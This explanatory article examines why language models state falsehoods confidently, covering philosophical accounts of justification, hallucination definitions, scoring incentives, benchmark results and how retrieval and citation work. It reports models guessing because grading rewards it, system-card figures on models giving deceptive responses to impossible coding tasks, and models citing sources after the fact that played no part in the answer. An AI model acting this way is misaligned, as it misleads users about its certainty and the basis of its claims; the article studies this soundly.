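# Fluent and Justified Answers from Language Models: Does Grounding in Sources Reduce Confident Error?

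## What separates a fluent answer from a justified one?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Many people now ask chatbots built on them factual questions that they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia or a search engine. The answers are nearly always grammatical, on topic and confident, but some are false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. Developers have tried to fix this by giving models documents to work from, often web search results, and having them cite those documents. Experiments can test whether this makes confident falsehoods rarer, but the results are hard to interpret without distinguishing an answer's truth from its support, because an answer can be true without any support or can rest on a source that is wrong.

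### How a model generates an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, without looking anything up. For example, if asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse, a model might give "Jon" a probability of 0.8 as the start of the answer and then give "Fosse" 0.99. The probability of the whole name is the product, about 0.79.

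The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each position they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The developers repeatedly make small adjustments to the model's parameters to lower the average penalty. They calculate the penalty the same way whether the text is true or false.

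A language model generates likely continuations, which can be true as a by-product. The philosopher Fisher (2024) points out that sentences naming Paris as the capital of France are far more common in the training text than sentences naming Berlin, so the likely continuation is also the true one. For an obscure fact, the training text may contain no such consensus, but the model still generates a likely-looking continuation.

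Next, developers tune the model on people's judgments of which answers are better. Raters who don't check the facts will still rate an answer higher for being clear and well worded. Many developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums and coding tasks. This training rewards correctness, but mostly that of the final answer. A lucky guess earns the same score as a well-grounded answer, which also encourages the model to guess.

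### Fluency, truth and confidence

A fluent answer reads as well-formed, natural and assured, whether or not it has adequate grounds. A true answer matches the facts. A justified answer has adequate grounds, such as a source that supports it or a reliable process that produced it. The training just described encourages fluency strongly, truth somewhat, and justification hardly at all.

Researchers use "confidence" in at least three senses. It can mean assured wording, such as "Jon Fosse won" rather than "I think it was Jon Fosse". It can mean the probability that the model assigns to an answer, which a reader normally never sees. It can also mean the choice to answer rather than abstain, where abstaining means declining to answer or replying that the answer is not known.

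An answer can easily be fluent without being justified. A model might give one novelist's name a probability of 0.4 and another's 0.35, then state flatly that the first novelist won, without indicating that the two were nearly tied. The probability of a string of words is also not quite the probability that a claim is true, since "Fosse", "Jon Fosse" and "the Norwegian playwright Jon Fosse" are separate strings that split the probability of a single answer.

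A confident error is a false statement that a model presents as fact, without hedging or declining to answer, whatever probability it assigns to the statement internally. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or measured, matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model labels a hundred answers "70% sure", about seventy are correct.

Errors are harder to count when a model can decline to answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 and is wrong on 15. Its error rate is 15% per question and 25% per attempt, which leaves out the questions it declined. If after some change it answers only 40 and is wrong on 12, its error per question falls to 12% but its error per attempt rises to 30%, so people could cite the first figure to promote the change or the second to criticize it.

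### One question, four answers

A model that answers closed-book uses only what it learned in training. Grounding in sources means giving the model documents and having it base its answer on them, with or without citations. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. Researchers call the supplied text sufficient context if it contains enough information for a definite answer.

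The Nobel question shows that an answer's truth and its support can vary independently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses the question with Haruki Murakami as the wrong answer. The table below adds invented documents to this example. "Supported" means that a document in the prompt backs the answer.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Jon Fosse won." The prompt contains the official announcement, which names Fosse. | "Jon Fosse won." The prompt contains only an article on how the committee votes, and the name is a lucky guess. |
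| **False** | "Haruki Murakami won." The prompt contains a hoax news page announcing a prize for Murakami. | "Haruki Murakami won." The prompt contains only the article on how the committee votes. |

The two true answers are word for word the same, and so are the two false ones, so nobody could tell from the wording alone whether an answer is supported. The hoax page also shows that adding a document can turn an unsupported answer into a supported one, but can replace a false answer with a true one only if the document is right and the model uses it properly.

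One common case fits the table badly. A model answers "Jon Fosse" closed-book, and it gets nearly every question about Nobel laureates right. Because no document supports the answer, the table groups it with lucky guesses, though it plainly isn't one. Whether to call it justified depends on an old dispute in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification.

### Must the grounds be available?

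Evidentialists hold that justification depends entirely on evidence. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) state that an attitude toward a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green ahead. The same person should suspend judgment on whether the number of ducks in existence is even, because the evidence favours neither answer. Abstention is a language model's counterpart to suspending judgment.

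Feldman and Conee's principle faces an objection that is also relevant to language models. Alfred has good evidence for a claim, in the form of two premises that together imply it. But he distrusts that kind of inference and believes the claim because he likes the sound of the sentence. Feldman and Conee answer that his belief is justified, because it fits his evidence, but not well-founded, because he doesn't hold it on the basis of that evidence.

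Much the same distinction applies to citations. Citation support means that the cited source backs the claim, while citation faithfulness means that the model drew the claim from that source rather than attaching the source afterwards. An answer whose footnote supports it but played no part in producing it is like Alfred's case.

A closed-book answer raises a different problem, since there may be no evidence for it. Feldman and Conee discuss a case from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, in which a man who is reliably clairvoyant, but has no evidence that he is, comes to believe that the President is in New York. They accept that one might call the belief "objectively probable", but they deny that it is well-founded, because the man has no reason for holding it. The correct answer "Jon Fosse" from a closed-book model looks rather similar. The model can no longer consult its training text and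 has only a very large set of numbers that the text helped to shape. An evidentialist could treat those numbers as something like stored memories, which some evidentialists accept as evidence. On a stricter reading, the answer is probable but not well-founded.

Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* that whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed. He does not assume that a justified believer can state a justification, or even has one. In one of his examples, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief could not possibly be false, but it is unjustified because the process behind it was faulty. Under Goldman's theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which means roughly a process that yields mostly true beliefs (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilism*). On this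 account, a model's closed-book answer can be justified without a source document, as long as the model is reliable on questions of that sort. An occasional wrong answer from the same process would also be justified.

The phrase "questions of that sort" is a problem because every belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and some describe more reliable kinds of process than others. Feldman and Conee give the example of Jones, who looks out of the window one evening, sees a luminous frisbee and believes it is a flying saucer. His process is reliable if we describe it as vision, less clearly so if we describe it as vision at night, and presumably unreliable if we describe it as believing in flying saucers against obvious evidence.

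This is a practical difficulty with language models. The answer "Jon Fosse" can be classed as an output of this model, an answer about literary prizes, an answer about a recent Nobel laureate, or a response to one exact prompt, and the model's accuracy could differ for each class. A test score measures how reliable a model is on questions like those in the test, but someone has to decide which questions count as similar. Past accuracy may also be a poor guide to next year's questions.

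Both theories are about beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether language models have any. Readers certainly do, so it may be more useful to ask whether they are justified in believing the answer. Feldman and Conee observe that ordinary perception comes with collateral evidence: we have learned, partly from other people, that when we seem to see a book there usually is one. Similarly, a reader who knows the model's record on Nobel laureates has evidence for its answer even if the answer cites nothing. A reader who can open the cited announcement has more direct evidence. A reader with neither can judge the answer only by its tone. Reliabilism therefore explains reasonably well how a closed-book answer might be justified in itself, while evidentialism better explains why people want to see sources.

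### The charge of bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, think that talk of grounds gives the models too much credit. In 2024 they argued that the output of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to the truth, unlike a liar, who cares about it enough to hide it. Frankfurt added that "bullshit need not be false", in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post about the Glasgow paper on the linguistics blog Language Log. A lucky guess therefore belongs in the same class as a false one.

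"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that they aim at convincing, human-like text, which is often true only because people often write true things. The paper concludes that this indifference makes ChatGPT's output at least "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper holds that ChatGPT may meet this standard too, but only on more controversial assumptions about minds. It concedes that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but replies that rocks don't produce text that looks like assertion.

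The Glasgow authors also argue that a model with access to a database uses it to make its text more convincing, not to convey what the database contains, so they expect little benefit from adding one. They cite tests from 2023 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 still made mistakes with the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha attached. This is weak evidence for a claim about models in general. The second half of their argument is also weaker now, because when developers train a model on checked answers, truth does help shape its output.

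Fisher agrees with much of this but objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter says things, and saying something normally takes an intention. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. If models lack minds, calling them indifferent speakers is a category error. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without reference to mental states, as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed that content for truth or falsity. A model that merely generates likely tokens meets this definition.

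On Fisher's account, though, the fault can be fixed. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a detailed story about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of the incident. Fisher gives this change little weight, noting that other users could still get false accounts from ChatGPT, but uses it to illustrate what a safeguard would look like. On this account, a system that checked its drafts against outside sources, or retrieved a statement instead of generating one freely, would no longer be bullshitting.

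That is a weak requirement, as Fisher acknowledges. The output can be false and the sources poor, as long as the system takes some account of truth. An answer copied from the hoax page about Murakami would meet it. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to ordinary RAG, because most such systems put the retrieved text in the prompt and generate a new answer token by token instead of presenting the retrieved statements themselves. Whether the text constrains that answer varies from case to case.

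In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) is less conciliatory. He argues that Fisher and other critics either failed to meet the Glasgow argument on its own terms or met only part of it, and that the argument itself has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims. He looks instead to philosophical accounts of what artefacts are for. He also presents evidence that the word harms education by undermining efforts to teach careful use. The question of function seems the right one to press, because whether a chatbot "aims" at truth depends on what its makers select for, which they can change.

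### What counts as a hallucination?

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also objects to the word "hallucination". The paper argues that models perceive nothing, so they cannot misperceive, and that a false output is not a malfunction, because the same process generates true ones. It also warns that the metaphor suggests a cure, which is to put the model in touch with real sources. Researchers still use the word, and they use it for at least two different things.

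Liu and colleagues trace how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summarising then applied the word to any passage that the input document did not support, even if it happened to be true. They later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from it. As models began answering general questions without a source, the word came closer to meaning plain factual error. Liu and colleagues show how these meanings conflict with the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarising might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a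 researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

One proposal defines hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, visible in the output. An evaluator must specify a reference world, which could be a single document, a database or the real world. The evaluator must also state what part of that world the model can access and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

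The "unknown" category changes which claims count as hallucinations. In another example, the retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital, and the model answers that its capital is Freedstadt and its population two million. The answer is a hallucination because the capital is false. The population is unknown, so it doesn't count against the model, though it would on the older definition because nothing in the document supports it. The definition doesn't cover hedged statements such as "X is likely true", but it does cover "X is 70% likely", because someone could show that to be wrong.

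Liu and colleagues want to distinguish hallucinations from incentive errors, where a model "may know it is uncertain" but training has pushed it toward confident answers. However, their formal test checks only whether the output contains a false claim, and an incentive error contains one too. Telling the two apart would take evidence about the model's internals, which the test doesn't require. The useful part of the proposal is that evaluators must name their reference world.

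Whether the Nobel answers count as hallucinations depends on the definition. If hallucination means lack of support, the lucky guess "Jon Fosse" is a hallucination and the answer taken from the hoax page is not. If it means a false claim about the real world, the hoax answer is a hallucination and the lucky guess is not. If the evaluator treats the supplied documents as the final authority, the hoax answer is again not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Suppose the technique only made a model decline to answer whenever its documents lacked the answer, and all the answers it withheld had been lucky guesses. Hallucinations would fall under the first definition but stay the same under the second, and users would have lost some correct answers.

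## Why do models state falsehoods with confidence?

In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a two-part explanation. The first part covers why training on text produces false statements, and the second covers why later training doesn't teach models to decline to answer. The paper defines a "hallucination" as a plausible falsehood, regardless of what the prompt or the training text supports.

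### Generating a true statement and recognising one

The argument starts with the task of labelling statements valid or invalid, which is easier than writing them. Half of the test statements are valid, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, we count a statement as labelled valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E.

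Both kinds of mistake on the test lead to false output. When a falsehood clears the threshold, the model gives it more than 1/E of the total probability and will sometimes generate it. When a true statement falls short, the reasoning is less direct. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold, taken as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text. The true ones among them can absorb very little of it, since each gets at most 1/E, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

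rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the valid/invalid test) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to everything above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

For example, a question about one person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no idea gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. These labels are correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so the model's error rate on the test is one half. V/E is 1/364 and δ is zero, so the formula puts the rate of false output at 363/364 or more. The model's actual rate is 364/365.

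The proof requires δ to be small, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. If δ were large, the model could lower its average penalty just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training usually makes improvements that simple. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after its first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning.

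False statements are still avoidable. A program would never make one if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". But it would model human text very poorly, and the first stage of training rewards modelling human text well.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can know a birthday only if the date was in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model lacks such facts by counting singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, which did not cover prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*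 (2023).

The proof uses singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, to estimate how much the model never saw, not to show that the model forgets whatever it saw only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appeared only once, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly a fifth. Someone whose birthday appears in just one obituary is a sign that many other people's obituaries are missing from the training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

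The exact bound subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate, including one for the size of the training sample. With a million examples, that correction is about 12 percentage points, more than half of a 20% singleton rate, but with a hundred million it is about 1.5 points. The bound also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. That assumption fits birthdays much better than a country's capital or the nationality of someone called Jon Fosse, which a model can often infer from related facts.

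Models can also make errors when the question contains the answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and answered correctly.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

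A gap in a model's knowledge explains why it would get Kalai's birthday wrong, and incentives help explain why it would give a date instead of declining. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, has a rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

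Suppose two models correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and errors carry no penalty, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second made 30 confident errors. A developer choosing between versions of a model by such scores would choose the one that guesses.

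The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0 a wrong answer costs nothing, which is the usual grading. At t = 0.75 it costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip.)

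| Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0 | Expected score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −1.40 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

Declining to answer scores zero under both grading schemes. A model that is 40% sure of a novelist's name should therefore give the name under the usual grading and decline at t = 0.75. At that threshold, the model that guessed, with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, would fall to −20, while the model that declined would keep its 60.

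Some school exams already deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to this practice. The instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can do well at every threshold, and the benchmarks developers already compete on should include the penalty. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

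### Objections

The scoring rule depends on the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. If the training text repeats a popular misconception often enough, a model might give it a probability of 0.95 and would then state it flatly at both t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers, but only half are right. At t = 0.75, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but the model actually loses an average of 1 point. Penalties could teach it over time to lower its confidence on such questions, but would not teach it the right answers. The theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors. The paper lists "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause, and notes that later training does reduce some common misconceptions.

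Even a perfectly calibrated model would make many confident errors. Among its answers given 95% confidence, one in twenty is wrong, and neither the reader nor the model can identify which. I think this is the most serious limit of calibration, because identifying the wrong answers requires evidence from outside the model.

The second half of the explanation also has less support than the first. Arithmetic shows that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but the claim that such scores made today's models guess is causal. The paper supports this claim with the benchmark survey and the comparison to exams, but doesn't test it by retraining a model under different scoring rules. Raters who prefer assured answers could produce the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the testing of its GPT-5 models, provides some indirect support. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking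 for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, OpenAI classed 17% of its responses as deceptive, against 47% for the older o3. The two models also differ in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reward.

Declining to answer also has drawbacks. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output. A confidence threshold of 0.75 withholds answers that are right 70% of the time, which seems sensible for a drug dose but overly cautious for a trivia question. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a mistake would depend on the harm it does, but consider this impractical for a shared benchmark.

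Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also fit long answers badly. A biography with one wrong date counts as wrong, and so does one invented throughout. A writer who is unsure of a date can also leave it out. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### How often models are wrong without sources

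SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers. OpenAI ran it without web access, so the results are closed-book. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong (error per question) | Declined | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
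| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The two small models know about the same amount. o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never declines. Out of every 100 questions, its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declines 51 more, with 49 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones. If o4-mini had declined 51 questions at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers. The newer model therefore appears to choose which questions to decline much better than chance, which means that something in the model tracks whether it is likely to be right. Its choices are still far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it gives are wrong.

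With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. The much more knowledgeable gpt-5-thinking would score −65, slightly worse than the mini version. All three would score higher by declining every question. The prompts didn't mention such a penalty, so these scores reflect the models' default behavior, not what they could do if instructed to be careful.

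OpenAI also tested longer answers by asking for biographies and detailed explanations, then having o3 list the factual claims in each response and check them on the web. With browsing off, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these prompts, but it did only slightly better than o3 on SimpleQA. A model's closed-book error rate evidently depends heavily on the questions it is asked.

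### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Those models are now more than a year old, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has evaluated newer ones. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5, except that they proposed stating the threshold in the prompt, while here the scoring implies it.

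When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, guessing barely improved even the best models' scores. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. In April 2026, the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real gain is probably larger than the figures suggest.

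Anthropic runs the public part of the same benchmark itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the other scale. That is slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, though within the margin of error. The newer model declines fewer questions and gives both more correct answers and more confident errors. If the two models know roughly the same things, the extra answers must have been right about half the time, because the net score hardly moved. Answers with that accuracy break even at t = 0.5 and would lose points at t = 0.75.

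Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is neither error per question nor error per attempt. Artificial Analysis defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference for Fable 5.2. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it got about 12% of questions wrong and gave partial answers or declined on about 9%. Its error rate per attempt is therefore about 13%, but its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because that rate divides the 12% it got wrong by the 21% it did not answer correctly. Reading the hallucination rate as the share of all its answers that are false would overstate that share more than fourfold.

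The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 39 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 49 has a rate of 12/61, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline and still makes the same 12 mistakes, its rate rises to 12/21, or 57%.

Conversely, a model can get a very low rate by answering few questions correctly and declining most of the rest. In June 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and another tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, was third at 8%. The rate indicates how readily a model guesses instead of declining, but it has to be read alongside accuracy.

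Developers now have some reason to care about it. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines nine evaluations, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call to penalize wrong guesses in rankings that developers already compete on. A model that declined every question would still get the full 5% for avoiding hallucination, but none of the 10% for accuracy.

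## How is an answer tied to sources, and where can the tie break?

The SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience scores come from models answering closed-book. If a system supplies documents, the answer depends on a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Several of these steps happen before the model generates any text.

### From documents to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave RAG its name. The system it describes is small by current standards, but many later ones follow the same steps. Suppose that system has a recent copy of Wikipedia instead of its original 2018 copy, and someone asks it who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.

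The system first splits every article into 100-word passages, which produced 21 million passages in the original version. It splits by word count regardless of meaning, so a passage might begin "He won the prize in 2023" while the winner's name is in the previous passage.

A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Another encoder does the same for the question. The developers trained these encoders so that a question's vector would match the vectors of passages containing its answer.

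The system scores each passage by multiplying its vector by the question's vector, number by number, and adding up the products. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is often 5 or 10. An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Lewis and colleagues found BM25 slightly better for checking factual claims, which tend to be full of names, but clearly worse for answering questions. For 90% of claims in the fact-checking task, their own system's top ten results included an article that annotators had marked as evidence, but for the other 10% the model received no such article.

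Finally, the system joins the question to a passage, and a language model, the generator, computes the probability of each possible answer. It does this separately for each of the k passages and then combines the results:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ (over the top k passages z) p_η(z|x) × Π (over tokens i) p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. The passage's weight, p_η(z|x), is proportional to e raised to the passage's score, so a passage that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The term p_θ is the probability of the next token, given the question, the passage and the answer so far. The product Π multiplies these probabilities over all the tokens, as in the earlier calculation for "Jon" and "Fosse", and Σ adds up the weighted results for the k passages. The retriever's parameters are η and the generator's are θ. The formula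 is approximate because it ignores every passage outside the top k.

With three passages and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Passage | Weight | Probability of "Jon Fosse" | Probability of "Haruki Murakami" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official announcement | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Article on how the committee votes | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hoax page | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.69 | 0.16 |

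Fosse wins easily. But the weights measure how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true. If the hoax page matched better and swapped weights with the announcement, Murakami would win by 0.63 to 0.23. The article behind 0.12 of Fosse's 0.69 doesn't name him, so that part must come from the generator's training.

Lewis and colleagues tested how closely answers follow the source documents by swapping them. They listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the system who held each one. With Wikipedia from the matching year, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. The documents therefore largely determined the answers to this kind of question.

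Retrieved passages don't fully determine the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The paper presents this as an advantage over systems that can only copy an answer from a passage. But the generator must have used partial clues in the passages or what it learned in training, and a reader couldn't tell which.

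A single sentence can draw on both retrieved passages and what the model learned in training. One version of the system reweights the passages at every token. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway, a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* had the most weight as the title began, but the weights evened out after the title's first token. The generator apparently needed the passage to choose the book but could then finish the title without it. The same kind of generator, given "The Sun" and no documents, also completed the title.

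Most current systems skip the sum and put all the passages into one prompt, so they have no weights showing how much each passage contributed.

### Search agents

The 2020 system searches once, using the question as the query. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* contrasts this "static retrieval" with a search agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, chooses its own queries and adapts them to what it finds.

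In an early example, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and save quotations. Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop, ran out of actions or reached the limit on the total length of its quotations.

OpenAI's current search tool lets its reasoning models search, open a page, and find text within a page. By default, the tool caps how much text from the results it returns during a run. It also limits the search context to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take in more. An agent can therefore open a long report without receiving the relevant paragraph.

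Agents also decide whether to search at all, and they differ widely in how often they do. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The study also examined conversations donated by 613 users, in which the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. The agents condensed long prompts into short queries, then added dates, places and names to later queries, some of them taken from earlier results. This usually helps, but a wrong name in the first result could misdirect the later queries.

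The search engine also matters, because two agents could ask the same thing and get quite different evidence. In these conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides the question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Their reports condense the pages they read, so the lead agent may not see a qualification in the original. The lead agent then decides whether to search further. Anthropic found that early versions sometimes kept searching after they had enough information, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. But *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests from agents and found that over 90% of multi-turn sessions had at most ten steps.

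Developers can also force an agent to stop searching and answer. The prompt printed in *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) allows one action per turn: search, compress the notes so far, or answer. The answer must be a name, number, date or short phrase, and the agent has to give one on the last turn. An agent that follows these instructions cannot abstain, however little it has found.

An agent that cites a search result may have used it only to confirm an answer it already suspected. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how many turns agents took on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. Agents finished a large group of questions in very few turns, which the paper attributes to their already suspecting the answer and running one or two searches to confirm it. This group largely disappeared on a new set of questions where prior knowledge was little help. Checking a guess is a sensible use of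 search, but the resulting citation doesn't show where the agent first got the answer.

### Four ways to produce a citation

One way to tie an answer to its sources is to number the passages in the prompt and have the model cite the numbers as it writes. The model generates a citation as it does any other token, because it is likely at that point in the text. Software can easily check that the number belongs to a real passage, but a valid number doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence or that the model used it.

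Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how weakly an answer can be tied to the source it cites. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

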